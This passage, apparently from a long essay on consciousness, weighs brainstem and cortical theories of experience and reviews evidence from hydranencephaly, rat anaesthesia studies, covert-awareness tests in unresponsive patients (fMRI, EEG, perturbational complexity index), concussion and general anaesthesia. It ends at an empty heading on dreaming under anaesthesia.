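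Most neuroscientists think the brainstem is an enabling condition for consciousness. On this view, the brainstem regulates arousal, while awareness belongs mainly to the cortex (Akbari, van Erp and Fisher, 2024, *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*). *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes the rival view, that experience arises in the upper brainstem, as a distinctly minority position, but the evidence does not definitively rule it out.

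The minority view goes back to the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and the neurologist Herbert Jasper, who treated people with epilepsy in the mid-twentieth century. Penfield operated under local anaesthetic, so his patients could talk to him while he removed parts of their cortex. According to *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* (2012), by the neuropsychologist Mark Solms and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, even the loss of a whole hemisphere deprived patients only of "certain forms of information" and did not end the conscious self. Damage to the upper brainstem did end it, and Penfield and Jasper concluded that the system responsible for consciousness lies there.

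Their operations show that no particular piece of cortex is necessary for experience, at least as far as a surgeon can judge by talking to a patient. But every patient still had a good deal of cortex, so the operations do not show that a person can do without it altogether.

Children with hydranencephaly are born with little or no cortex. In 2004, the Swedish neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week at Disney World with five families that included such children, according to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* The children giggled, played with toys and reacted emotionally to what was going on around them. In his 2007 paper *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker argued that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness by bringing together what an animal perceives, what it needs and what it might do next. Doctors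 often classify these children as vegetative because they have no cortex, but this assumes that consciousness requires a cortex, which Merker disputes.

The children cannot speak, so nobody can ask them what they feel. Matthias Michel, a philosopher who thinks that experience needs a cortex, points out that much human behaviour is unconscious. The children's laughter, like the responses of people with blindsight, might happen without any experience behind it. Solms, who has also spent time with such children, answers that we have the same evidence that they feel things as we have that dogs and cats do. This is a fair reply to someone who doubts other minds in general, but Michel accepts that dogs and cats are conscious, partly because their brains are organised like ours.

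Most of these children have a little cortex left, which also complicates the case. When a brain develops without the rest, its brainstem may take on functions it does not normally have. Adults who lose much of their cortex to oxygen starvation often end up awake but unresponsive, which would be surprising if the brainstem alone could sustain feeling and the behaviour that goes with it. But oxygen starvation can also damage the hypothalamus and brainstem, so the loss of cortex may not be the only cause of their unresponsiveness.

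Solms thinks that researchers have been misled by studying vision, which can happen unconsciously. If they had started with feelings such as hunger, fear and pain, he argues, they would have found states that are conscious by nature and depend on much older parts of the brain. On his account, feelings let an animal with several competing needs decide which to deal with first. He cites evidence that electrical stimulation deep in the brain can cause sudden depression or fear. Michel's side replies that the stimulation may produce those feelings by changing activity in the cortex. The dispute also affects when we should expect consciousness to begin. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026), a review from the universities of Oviedo and Cape Town, argues that because the relevant brainstem structures mature early, a fetus may have primitive feelings in the last three months of pregnancy, well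 before its cortex matures.

### The brainstem theory and the rats

Marshall Devor, a pain researcher in Jerusalem, came to the same dispute through anaesthetics. In 2001 he and a colleague injected tiny amounts of the anaesthetic pentobarbital at points throughout the brains of rats. At one small site in the upper brainstem, the drug made the rats go limp and stop reacting to pain, and their EEG came to resemble sleep. Baron and Devor report that ten billionths of a litre, which reaches about 1,900 nerve cells, was enough, and that an injection less than a millimetre off target did nothing. The effect began within a minute or two, too soon for the drug to have spread to the cortex, and the same dose had no effect when injected into the bloodstream. Other laboratories have reproduced the result with barbiturates such as pentobarbital, but one of them failed to reproduce it with propofol,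 the other main drug that Devor's group has used.

Experience does not seem to arise at this site, because destroying the site does not end experience. Rats without it slept less than normal rats and lost consciousness only at nearly lethal doses of pentobarbital or propofol. Temporarily silencing the site with a local anaesthetic did not make rats unconscious either. Baron and Devor suggest that general anaesthetics silence cells there that normally inhibit their neighbours. Once released, the neighbouring cells send out signals that suppress activity in the cortex. Baron and Devor think of the site as a switch and say that it is not the "center of consciousness".

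The experiments therefore show that a tiny part of the brainstem can turn consciousness off, but not that the brainstem produces it. Someone who thinks experience occurs in the cortex would expect consciousness to stop when the brainstem suppresses the cortex.

Devor and his colleague Mark Baron go further on other grounds in their Brainstem Theory of Consciousness, published in The Neuroscientist in August 2026. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, explains that they borrow the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness but define the two terms unusually. For them, access consciousness covers the particular things a person is aware of, such as sights and memories, and phenomenal consciousness is the bare sense of being a "me inside", which remains when you close your eyes and cover your ears. Block would also count what it is like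 to see red as phenomenal. So when Devor and Baron say that the brainstem generates phenomenal consciousness, they mean the presence of a subject, and they think the cortex supplies most of what that subject experiences.

Researchers who think consciousness may arise in the brainstem rely mainly on evidence about pain. Starr (2026), in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*, writes that stimulating the cortex can make people see flashes or hear sounds that are not there but rarely causes pain, and that pain has no dedicated area in the cortex as vision and hearing do. Baron and Devor, in *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (2022), note that people with epilepsy rarely feel pain as a seizure begins, although seizures often start with other sensations. They also cite a patient who could still feel pain fully despite extensive damage to the cortical areas that researchers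 most associate with it. Baron, Minert and Devor (2025), in *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience*, suggest that raw consciousness first appeared with pain, and that the cortex evolved much later as a kind of supercomputer feeding the older system.

Any cortical theory has to account for these odd facts about pain. But they may show only that pain depends on activity spread over much of the cortex, which would make it hard to trigger with one electrode or abolish with one lesion. Pain is also a content of consciousness, like a colour or a sound. Even if it arises in the brainstem, it wouldn't follow that the "me inside" does.

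Focused ultrasound, a new technique that can stimulate structures deep in the brain without surgery, may make the question easier to test. Michel and Daniel Freeman, a neurophysiologist who takes the opposite view, have written a paper together on using it to study consciousness. Michel has said he would reconsider his view, and "would be blown away", if stimulation below the cortex restored the feeling of pain to someone who had lost it through damage to the cortex.

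## Unresponsive patients: telling lost consciousness from lost response

Doctors judged the coma patients in these brainstem studies to be unconscious mainly because they did not respond. Terry Wallis's case suggests that this judgement can be wrong for years. If every unresponsive patient were still aware, brain injury would provide no cases of consciousness ending before death, and the dependence thesis would lose some of its best evidence. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tell patients who have lost experience from patients who have lost only the ability to show it.

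### The bedside examination

Many specialists use the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. Joseph Giacino, a rehabilitation researcher now at Harvard Medical School, developed it in the early 2000s. An examiner tests the patient's hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal in a standard way and scores each separately. The diagnosis depends on which responses the patient gives, not on the total score.

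In McDonough's *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma* (2026), Giacino describes the examination as going up a ladder. He starts by checking whether the patient does anything on purpose, such as turning towards his voice. A patient who does not, and whose eyes stay closed, is in a coma. Most patients open their eyes within about two weeks of the injury. Those who still do nothing on purpose have unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, although they may blink, grimace or pull a hand away from a pinch by reflex.

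Patients who brush hair from their eyes, follow a moving object with their gaze or squeeze a hand on request are in a minimally conscious state. Researchers call it "minimally conscious state plus" if patients follow commands or say intelligible words, and "minimally conscious state minus" if they show only other signs of awareness. Patients leave the minimally conscious state when they can reliably answer simple yes-or-no questions or properly use an everyday object, for example by putting a cup to their mouth.

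A patient who seems to be in a coma may have locked-in syndrome, which leaves people awake and clear-headed but paralysed, often able to move only their eyes. Nobody will find out unless someone asks the patient to look up or down. Doctors also miss small movements that patients make on request. Columbia University's *AI Spots Hidden Signs of Consciousness in Comatose Patients Before Doctors Do* (2025) describes a program that tracked patients' faces while someone told them to open their eyes or stick out their tongue. On average, the program detected eye movements 4.1 days earlier than physicians did, and tongue movements 8.3 days earlier.

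Doctors diagnose unresponsive wakefulness syndrome when they find no sign of awareness, so anything that hides the signs can lead to the wrong diagnosis. A blind patient cannot follow a mirror, and a patient with damage to Wernicke's area may not understand a request to squeeze a hand. *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (Schnakers and colleagues, 2009) reports that 18 of 44 patients whose medical teams had agreed that they were vegetative showed signs of awareness when examined with Giacino's scale. Awareness can also come and go over a day or a week, so even a careful examiner can miss it. Wannez and colleagues (2017) examined patients repeatedly within a short period and found that a single session would have missed signs of awareness in about a third of cases.

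Doctors and relatives can also make the opposite mistake and judge a patient minimally conscious when she is not conscious at all. Her hand may close by reflex when her daughter puts her fingers in it and asks for a squeeze. The neurologist Lionel Naccache has argued that some of the accepted signs of the minimally conscious state, such as following a mirror with the eyes, show only that the cortex is helping to control behaviour. A patient might respond to the mirror without experiencing it, as people with blindsight respond to things they don't consciously see.

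Mistakes in either direction can do serious harm. McDonough cites research suggesting that 70 per cent of deaths from traumatic brain injury in intensive care follow a decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, often within three days. Once these patients have died, nobody can find out whether any of them were aware or would have become aware.

### Following instructions in a scanner

In 2006, Adrian Owen and his colleagues published a way of testing for awareness that does not require the patient to move. They tested a young woman who had suffered extensive brain damage in a traffic accident and was still in a vegetative state about six months later. They put her in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood flow to active parts of the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis at some times and walking from room to room through her house at others.

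The researchers chose these tasks because they reliably produce different patterns of brain activity in healthy people. Imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain that helps plan movements. Imagining the rooms of a house activates the parahippocampal gyrus, which lies deep in the temporal lobe and helps people find their way around. The woman's scans showed the expected pattern for each task, and the researchers could not distinguish them from those of healthy volunteers.

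Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically, as a familiar name may do even in a sleeping person. The researchers replied that healthy volunteers who heard the same words without being asked to imagine anything did not show the same activity. They added that the woman's brain activity continued for about 30 seconds, until they told her to rest, whereas an automatic response to a word usually fades within seconds.

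To pass this test, a patient has to understand an instruction, remember it, keep following it and stop on cue. In Block's terms, passing is strong evidence of access, and we have to infer experience from it. Few people who accept a patient's spoken description of her pain as evidence of experience have a good reason to reject the woman's result, because a sceptic could say of either patient that her brain produced the response without her experiencing anything.

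In *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010), Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues gave the test to 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège. Five passed, four of whom had been diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. When doctors examined the five again at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three but none in the other two.

The researchers then used the tasks to ask one man questions about his life, such as whether his father had a particular name. They asked him to imagine tennis for "yes" and his house for "no". The review *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* reports that he answered five of six questions correctly. On the sixth, the scan showed almost no activity in either region, so the researchers could not read an answer. Someone guessing would get all five readable answers right about once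 in 32 attempts. Doctors could not communicate with him at all at the bedside. McDonough notes that researchers have rarely managed this kind of exchange with other patients.

### How many patients can follow instructions

These studies were small, and each group used its own methods. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined data on 353 adults from six centres, collected between 2006 and 2023. Each patient had a bedside examination on Giacino's scale and, within a week of it, a test of command-following with fMRI, EEG or both. In the EEG test, a patient might be asked to imagine opening and closing a hand, and a computer would analyse the recording for changes in the brain's rhythms.

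Of the 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) followed them on at least one brain test. Researchers call this condition cognitive motor dissociation. It may result from damage to the fibres that link the thalamus to the parts of the cortex that control movement, so that patients who try to move their hands cannot.

The 25 per cent figure combines two groups. It includes 101 patients in a minimally conscious state minus, who had already shown some awareness, and 32 of them passed. The other 140 were in a coma or a vegetative state, so their doctors would have called them unconscious, and 28 of them (20 per cent) passed. The 20 per cent figure is more useful for judging how often doctors mistake a loss of response for a loss of consciousness.

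Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside. Only 43, or 38 per cent, passed on fMRI or EEG. The other 69 failed although they had responded at the bedside. The brain tests are harder than squeezing a hand because the patient has to concentrate for minutes at a time. The researchers also set strict statistical thresholds so that random activity would not count as a response. In small groups of healthy volunteers, the pass rate ranged from 70 to 100 per cent, depending on the centre.

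A failed test therefore cannot justify calling a patient unconscious. Suppose a doctor thinks there is an even chance that a patient can follow commands. If the test detects only 38 per cent of people who can, and never passes anyone who cannot, the doctor should still think the chance is about 38 per cent after a failed test. This estimate is rough, because patients whose abilities are hidden may do better or worse on the test than patients who respond openly. The test also misses people who are aware but deaf, too confused to concentrate or unable to understand speech.

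The results differed widely between methods and centres. Bodien and colleagues measured agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 0 when two tests agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.02 to 0.04 between fMRI and EEG, and 0.09 to 0.15 between the bedside examination and either brain test. The proportion of patients with cognitive motor dissociation ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another. The centres recruited different patients and used different tasks, which probably explains some of this spread.

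Agreement this low is more likely to mean that patients' awareness fluctuated between sessions, or that fMRI and EEG detect somewhat different abilities, than that many of the positive results are accidents. If one unconscious patient in 20 passed each test by luck, about one in 10 of those who took both would pass at least one. In fact, 36 of the 79 patients who took both (46 per cent) passed at least one. Whether awareness fluctuates or the tests detect different abilities, a single test on a single day gives a poor picture of any one patient.

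### Controlling a tone

Patients in intensive care are often too ill to be moved to a scanner. Jan Claassen, a neurologist at Columbia University, has instead used EEG, which hospitals already use in intensive care units to look for hidden seizures. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center, his team reported in 2019 on 104 unresponsive patients with recent brain injuries. The team played them recorded instructions to move a hand, and a machine-learning program found signs in the EEG that about 15 per cent of the patients were trying to comply.

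In October 2026, the journal Brain published the team's next step, work on a device that lets patients try to control a sound. Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) explains that the patient hears beeps through headphones, and a recorded voice asks them to change how fast the beeps come by trying to open and close their hands. During the attempt, a computer analyses the patient's EEG and adjusts the beeps. The voice encourages patients when the beeps change and congratulates them when they reach the target.

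The team tried this with 41 unresponsive patients a few days after admission. After brief training, 13 of them could control the tone, as Lenz (2026) reports in *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken*. These 13 included every patient in whom a separate EEG had found cognitive motor dissociation, and they were considerably more likely than the others to regain consciousness and independence later. The study was small and took place at one hospital, and the device does not yet allow a conversation. But a patient who speeds up a tone when asked is visibly controlling it, which is harder to dismiss as an automatic reaction than a pattern on a scan.

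Later recovery gives some evidence that these tests detect something real. In the 2019 study, 7 of the 16 patients who had shown cognitive motor dissociation (44 per cent) could manage on their own for at least eight hours a day after a year, compared with 12 of 84 others (14 per cent). Inside Precision Medicine's *Covert Brain Activity Predicts Recovery After Acute Brain Injury* describes a later study of 193 patients, in which Claassen's team again found that those who responded to commands on EEG recovered sooner. However, patients with less brain damage are more likely both to pass the test and to recover, so recovery cannot prove that a patient was aware on the day of the test. McDonough adds that some other studies have found no link between hidden awareness and recovery.

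### Measuring complexity with a magnetic pulse

Unlike all these tests, the perturbational complexity index does not depend on the patient's cooperation. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues introduced it in 2013 in *A theoretically based index of consciousness independent of sensory processing and behavior*. It is based on the theory that a conscious brain must be integrated, so that its parts affect one another, and differentiated, so that the parts do different things. The index is a single number that is high only when both conditions hold.

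A researcher holds a magnetic coil against the patient's head and delivers a brief pulse, which makes nerve cells in the cortex beneath it fire. The pulse bypasses the eyes and ears, and the patient does not have to understand or do anything. An EEG cap with about 60 electrodes records how the activity spreads over the next few hundred milliseconds. Because a single response is noisy, the researchers average the responses to many pulses.

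A computer then estimates where in the cortex the recorded activity came from and makes a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. It enters a 1 wherever the pulse caused activity clearly above the usual background and a 0 everywhere else. It then measures how far the table can be compressed, like a computer file, by counting the distinct pieces needed to write it out. For example, the string 010101010101 needs only three pieces: a 0, a 1 and a long repetition. The equally long string 011000101110 needs six.

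The formula is:

PCI = (c × log₂ L) / (L × H)

Here c is the number of pieces and L is the number of entries in the table. H is the entropy of the table, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the proportion of entries that are 1. Dividing by H is necessary because a table with very few 1s is easy to compress whatever their pattern. A random table with the same size and proportion of 1s would need roughly (L × H) / log₂ L pieces, so the index compares the brain's response with a random one and usually falls between 0 and 1.

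A brain scores low if the activity dies out near the coil, because the table then has little more than a small patch of 1s. Such a pattern suggests that the parts of the cortex are not influencing one another. A brain also scores low if the whole cortex responds with one large, uniform wave, because the table is then full of repetition. A high score requires activity that spreads widely and follows a different course in different places.

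Casali and colleagues found that healthy people scored between 0.44 and 0.67 when awake, and between 0.12 and 0.31 in deep sleep or under any of three anaesthetics. Among the injured patients, those with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome scored in the same low range, two with locked-in syndrome scored above 0.5, and minimally conscious patients scored in between.

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) set a threshold by testing 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, 102 of them healthy and 48 with brain injuries. Each person's highest score was above 0.31 if they had reported experiences and no higher than that if they had reported none. The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the cut-off to separate people who reported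 experiences from those who didn't. In a better test, they applied it to other patients, and 36 of 38 who were minimally conscious scored above it.

They also tested 43 patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. In 13, the cortex did not respond to the pulse at all. Another 21 had a simple response, in the range seen in deep sleep, and nine scored above the threshold, as conscious people do. Most of those nine showed signs of awareness within six months.

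The index has a weakness that is hard to remove, because the researchers decided who had been unconscious by waking people up and asking them. Someone who had an experience but forgot it would have counted as unconscious, and the threshold would then partly mark the point at which people can remember. Injured patients also present a practical problem, since a pulse over dead tissue produces no response even if the rest of the cortex is working. Casarotto and colleagues reduced this risk by stimulating several places and using the highest score.

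### Does consciousness come in levels?

People can easily read a number between 0 and 1 as an amount of consciousness. Doctors often talk this way too, placing coma at the bottom of a scale, the minimally conscious state in between and ordinary wakefulness at the top. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen, who had led the tennis study, criticised this view in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016).

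One of their objections is that consciousness does not seem to come in degrees. You can be conscious of more things than someone else, or see them more sharply, but it doesn't follow that you are more conscious. Either there is something it is like to be you or there is not. Their other objection is that global states do not fall into a single order. People who are dreaming may have vivid, detailed experiences but reason badly and respond to nothing around them, while a minimally conscious patient may respond to a voice but experience very little. It is not clear which should rank higher. Bayne and his colleagues proposed describing each state along several dimensions, such as which contents can become conscious and what the person can use them for.

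Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard replied in the same year that consciousness can have several dimensions and still have degrees and levels. The same is true of health. Nobody can rank a man with a bad back against a man with asthma, but both are healthier than someone dying of pneumonia. Similarly, if a fully awake person exceeds a minimally conscious one in every respect, it is reasonable to say that the first is at a higher level of consciousness, even if dreaming has no fixed place in the order.

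The remaining objection is that experience itself is all or nothing. Andrew Lee, in *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), argues that it makes sense to call one creature more conscious than another, but that whether consciousness actually comes in degrees depends on what it turns out to be. A theory that identifies consciousness with a quantity, such as the amount of information a system integrates, allows for degrees, while one that requires information to cross some threshold may not. If Lee is right, nobody can settle the question just by thinking about the word "conscious".

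Whether experience comes in degrees affects what we can learn from brain damage. If it does, some people with dementia may be losing it gradually, even though their behaviour does not show it. If it does not, an injury either ends experience or leaves the person conscious, and we can learn only from cases in which it has ended. The complexity index is useful on either view, provided that we use it to judge whether a patient is conscious and do not take a score of 0.6 to mean more consciousness than a score of 0.45.

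### Which losses are real

In one study, roughly a fifth of the patients who seemed unconscious at the bedside passed a command-following test. In the other, about a fifth of a different group scored above the complexity threshold. We don't know whether the two tests would identify the same people. But many patients who seem to have lost consciousness have lost only the ability to respond, so a patient's failure to respond is weak evidence for the dependence thesis.

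The evidence about the other patients is stronger than command-following tests alone could provide. If the index misses only about two in 38 conscious patients, then a doctor who starts by giving a patient an even chance of being conscious should lower it to about 5 per cent after a low score, but only to 38 per cent after a failed command test. This assumes that the cortex responds to the magnetic pulse in much the same way in patients with hidden awareness as in minimally conscious patients, which nobody can check directly. Still, when a patient shows no sign of awareness in repeated examinations, fails the command tests and has a cortex that barely responds to the pulse, we would need a special reason to think that experience continues.

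Among patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, Bodien and colleagues found cognitive motor dissociation in 39 of 108 with head injuries but in only four of 45 whose hearts had stopped. A head injury often tears the connections between brain regions while leaving much of the cortex alive. When the heart stops, the cortex loses its oxygen, and large parts of it may die. The difference is some further evidence that some unresponsive patients have lost consciousness, not just the ability to respond, though survivors of cardiac arrest may also do worse on the test for other reasons.

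Someone who thinks that experience arises in the brainstem can accept all of this and still doubt that patients who fail these tests are unconscious. The index measures the response of the cortex, and the command tests require language and planning, which also depend on the cortex. If Merker or Solms is right, a patient whose cortex has stopped responding might fail every test and still feel something like pain. These methods therefore give good evidence that some injured people have lost the experience that the cortex supports, but whether they have lost all experience depends on what the brainstem can do without a working cortex.

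## Concussion and anaesthesia: lost experience or lost memory of it

People who come round after an operation or a blow to the head can tell us what it was like, which permanently unresponsive patients cannot. Most say it was like nothing. They remember the anaesthetist's voice, or the ball coming towards them, and then a different room. These reports would be strong evidence for the dependence thesis if they showed that experience can stop and start again in a living body. But people can report only what they remember, and a gap in memory does not prove a gap in experience.

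### Two men who could not keep their experiences

In 1985 a viral infection of the brain destroyed the hippocampus on both sides in Clive Wearing, an English conductor and musicologist. Afterwards he could remember new events for less than a minute. For years he kept a diary in which, every few minutes, he noted the time, wrote that he was now properly awake for the first time, and crossed out the previous entry, which made the same claim. When people showed him earlier entries in his own handwriting, he insisted that he had not been conscious when he wrote them. He compared his life since the illness to being dead.

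Anyone in the room could see that he was mistaken, because he talked, joked, played the piano and was overjoyed whenever his wife came in. His denial was sincere, and only he could have known from first-hand experience, but he was relying on his memory, which had retained nothing.

In 1953, surgeons removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a young American with severe epilepsy, and he formed almost no lasting memories in the remaining 55 years of his life. The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked him to remember the number 584. Fifteen minutes later he still remembered it, and he explained that the digits add up to 17, so he had held on to the 8, subtracted it from 17 to get 9, and split the 9 into 5 and 4. About a minute later he had forgotten the number, the method and that anyone had asked him to remember anything.

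Milner could talk to Molaison about what he was doing during those fifteen minutes, so he was clearly conscious. Such conversation is usually impossible under anaesthesia or in the seconds after a blow to the head.

### Concussion

Concussion is a disturbance of brain function caused by a blow or jolt, usually with nothing wrong on an ordinary scan. Under the American Congress of Rehabilitation Medicine's 2023 criteria, a doctor needs a plausible cause and must rule out better explanations, such as alcohol. The doctor can then diagnose concussion from one observed sign of disturbed brain function, such as loss of consciousness, confusion, amnesia for what happened just after the injury, or a seizure. A patient with none of these signs may still qualify with two or more symptoms, such as headache and feeling foggy, if an examination or blood test also finds something wrong. The injury no longer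 counts as mild if unconsciousness lasts more than half an hour or the memory gap lasts more than a day.

Most people with a concussion do not lose consciousness. In research on American college footballers published in 2003, about 6 per cent of concussed players passed out, while about a quarter had some amnesia. The proportion who pass out is higher among people who go to hospital after crashes and falls, partly because people who pass out are more likely to go.

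A blow is much more likely to knock someone out if it makes the head turn. The skull turns first and the soft brain lags behind, so layers of tissue slide past one another and stretch the long nerve fibres between distant regions. A sudden stretch can damage a fibre that would survive a slow one. Charged particles leak in, the fine tubes that carry materials along the fibre may break, and the fibre stops passing on signals, either for minutes or permanently. In the 1970s Ayub Ommaya and Thomas Gennarelli jolted monkeys' heads either in a straight line or in an arc, and only the monkeys whose heads rotated lost consciousness.

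The upper brainstem is vulnerable because the heavy hemispheres twist on it. In 2000 Douglas Smith and his colleagues reported that rotating pigs' heads in one plane caused immediate coma, while rotating them in another did not. The severity of the coma correlated with damage to fibres in the brainstem, not in the hemispheres. This fits the evidence from strokes, but the pigs' injuries were severe, so the finding may not apply to brief concussions. When a footballer is knocked out for ten seconds, the cause may be a brief failure of the brainstem, a burst of abnormal activity across the cortex, or a brief loss of communication between the cortex and thalamus, and nobody knows which is most common.

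A player who is knocked out goes limp and responds to nothing. A dazed player may stay on his feet with his eyes open, but he answers slowly or lines up with the wrong team. An amnesic player can seem entirely normal, finish the match, and remember none of it that evening. One blow can cause all three in succession, and the next day the player may be unable to tell them apart, because each leaves a gap in his memory.

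In the early 1970s, Phillip Yarnell and Steve Lynch questioned American football players on the field straight after a concussion. Some could say which play the team had been running and how they had been hit, but when asked again a few minutes later, they had forgotten. The moments they forgot came just before the blow, when they had been running and blocking in front of a crowd, so they must have experienced those moments and then lost the memory of them.

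A witness who was watching and spoke to the player can establish that he did not answer. But witnesses are poor judges of how long this lasted, and a team-mate who arrives late may mistake confusion for unconsciousness or the reverse. Video shows the timing accurately. Doctors at professional matches look for agreed signs, such as a fall with no attempt to break it, stiffened limbs, lack of movement and a blank look. A player who falls without putting out his hands has very probably lost control of his body, but footage cannot show whether he was still seeing a flash or hearing ringing.

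If a concussed player later describes the physiotherapist kneeling over him, and could not have learned this from film of the match or from friends, he was conscious at that point. If he describes nothing, he may have been unconscious, or he may have been conscious but not stored the experience. Many players say they were knocked out only because they have a gap in their memory, and a doctor who writes this down has recorded a loss of memory as a loss of consciousness.

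In a concussion, experience is most likely to be absent during the seconds when a player lies limp, but these pass too quickly for anyone to set up an EEG. An anaesthetist can deliberately produce a similar state, hold it steady for hours and record the brain throughout.

### How anaesthetics work

Patients under general anaesthesia do not move, react to pain or remember and, as far as anyone can tell, do not experience anything. These effects can occur separately. Baron and Devor describe experiments on goats in which researchers separated the blood supply of the brain from that of the spinal cord. Anaesthetic that reached only the spinal cord left the animals limp and unreactive to pain but still conscious. A patient's stillness during an operation is therefore poor evidence of unconsciousness, even without a muscle relaxant, which paralyses the patient but does not affect the mind.

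Propofol, the drug anaesthetists most often inject to make patients unconscious, acts mainly on GABA(A) receptors. When GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, attaches to these receptors on a nerve cell, a channel opens and the cell becomes less likely to fire. Propofol strengthens and prolongs this inhibition. Inhaled anaesthetics such as isoflurane and sevoflurane do this too, and have many other effects. Dexmedetomidine, a sedative, reduces the release of noradrenaline and produces brain rhythms close to those of natural sleep. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, which respond to the brain's main excitatory chemical.

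None of these drugs simply switches the brain off. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) reviews recordings made inside people's skulls as propofol took effect. Around the time they stopped responding, a wave slower than one cycle per second appeared in the cortex. Nerve cells kept firing, but only during part of each wave, so activity became fragmented in time and across regions. Brain scans show that propofol also weakens links among the frontal and parietal areas, and between those areas and the thalamus, while the areas that first handle sight and sound stay fairly well connected. A noise can still reach the auditory cortex but has much less effect on the rest of the brain.

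Experiments on mice suggest how this might happen inside single cells. Large output cells deep in the cortex have long branches that reach towards its surface, where they collect signals from other cortical areas. In awake mice, stimulating the tips of these branches made the whole cell fire strongly. Under anaesthesia this effect disappeared, so the cell could no longer combine signals from below with signals from elsewhere in the cortex.

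Ketamine makes the cortex more active. It quiets some inhibitory cells, and in the mouse cortex many active cells fell silent while silent ones became active. But Kordas notes that ketamine, like propofol, weakens signals from the frontal to the parietal cortex. Drugs that share this effect can leave people in very different states, so weakened frontal signals alone are not a sure sign that experience has gone.

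The same drugs impair memory, partly through effects separate from sedation. In mice bred without α5, a component of a type of GABA(A) receptor common in the hippocampus, the anaesthetic etomidate did not impair memory, but it caused as much sedation and loss of posture as in normal mice. In 25 human volunteers, a dose of propofol too low to stop them responding disturbed communication between the hippocampus and another brain region, and the disturbance was associated with how well they later remembered. So under anaesthesia, a patient may lose the ability to store experiences before losing the ability to have them.

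### Awake, dreaming or nothing

Researchers who study anaesthesia now distinguish being unresponsive from being unconscious. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* sets out the usual terms. In connected consciousness, people's experience depends on what their senses take in, as in waking life. In disconnected consciousness, they have experiences, such as dreams, that come from within and seldom relate to their surroundings. In unconsciousness, they have no experience at all. A patient may lie equally still in any of these states.

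Connected consciousness is the kind that patients fear during surgery. Since the 1970s anaesthetists have been able to look for it with the isolated forearm test. Before giving the muscle relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm to keep the drug from reaching the hand. The rest of the body is paralysed, but a patient who hears and understands a request to squeeze can still do so with that hand.

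In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), researchers at six sites tried this with 260 adults just after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube down the windpipe, which is a strong stimulus. Twelve patients (4.6 per cent) squeezed on command, and five of them squeezed again to signal that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned afterwards remembered anything from the operation.

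The responders in that study tended to be younger, so Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022) tested 338 patients aged 18 to 40 in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*. Thirty-seven of them (11 per cent) responded to commands. Women responded about twice as often as men, and patients who received anaesthetic continuously until the tube went in responded less often than others. According to the University of Sydney (2022), nobody remembered the commands, although one person clearly recalled the surgery.

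Lennertz and colleagues also sometimes played patients nonsense, to check whether they were obeying the words or just moving at the sound of a voice. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse. That difference is only slightly larger than chance would readily produce, so some of the movements were probably not deliberate responses. The second squeeze for pain in the earlier study is harder to explain as a reaction to a voice.

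Kordas cites a meta-analysis with a higher figure, in which 393 of 1,131 patients responded at some point during induction or maintenance of anaesthesia. It pooled small studies of generally low quality, with many different drugs and doses, so it would be a mistake to tell patients that a third of them will be awake. But even the lowest of these rates is well above the rate of later recall. The largest studies that questioned patients afterwards found that one to four in a thousand remembered being aware. Even if only a few per cent can respond during the operation, most of those who do forget it.

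Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, doubts that the test shows how ordinary anaesthetised patients are. In light anaesthesia without muscle relaxants, patients often jerk or grimace, but nobody has reported one who obeyed a command, and two trials with 300 patients looked for such cases and found none. By contrast, patients paralysed except for one arm rarely move it spontaneously but do obey commands. Pandit suggests that paralysis itself arouses the brain, because the cortex is roused when the brain signals for a movement and none follows. He cites a British audit in which accidental awareness occurred in about one in 8,000 general anaesthetics with a muscle relaxant and one in 136,000 without.

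If Pandit is right, the test partly creates the state it detects, and it overestimates how often patients without muscle relaxants are aware. He also prefers not to say whether the movements show consciousness. But patients who squeeze in reply to a spoken question about pain are using information to control what they do, which is access in Block's sense, and we would normally take their answer as evidence that they felt something. Even a few such patients are enough to raise the memory problem, because they were probably in pain but had nothing to report when they woke up.

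### Dreaming under anaesthesia

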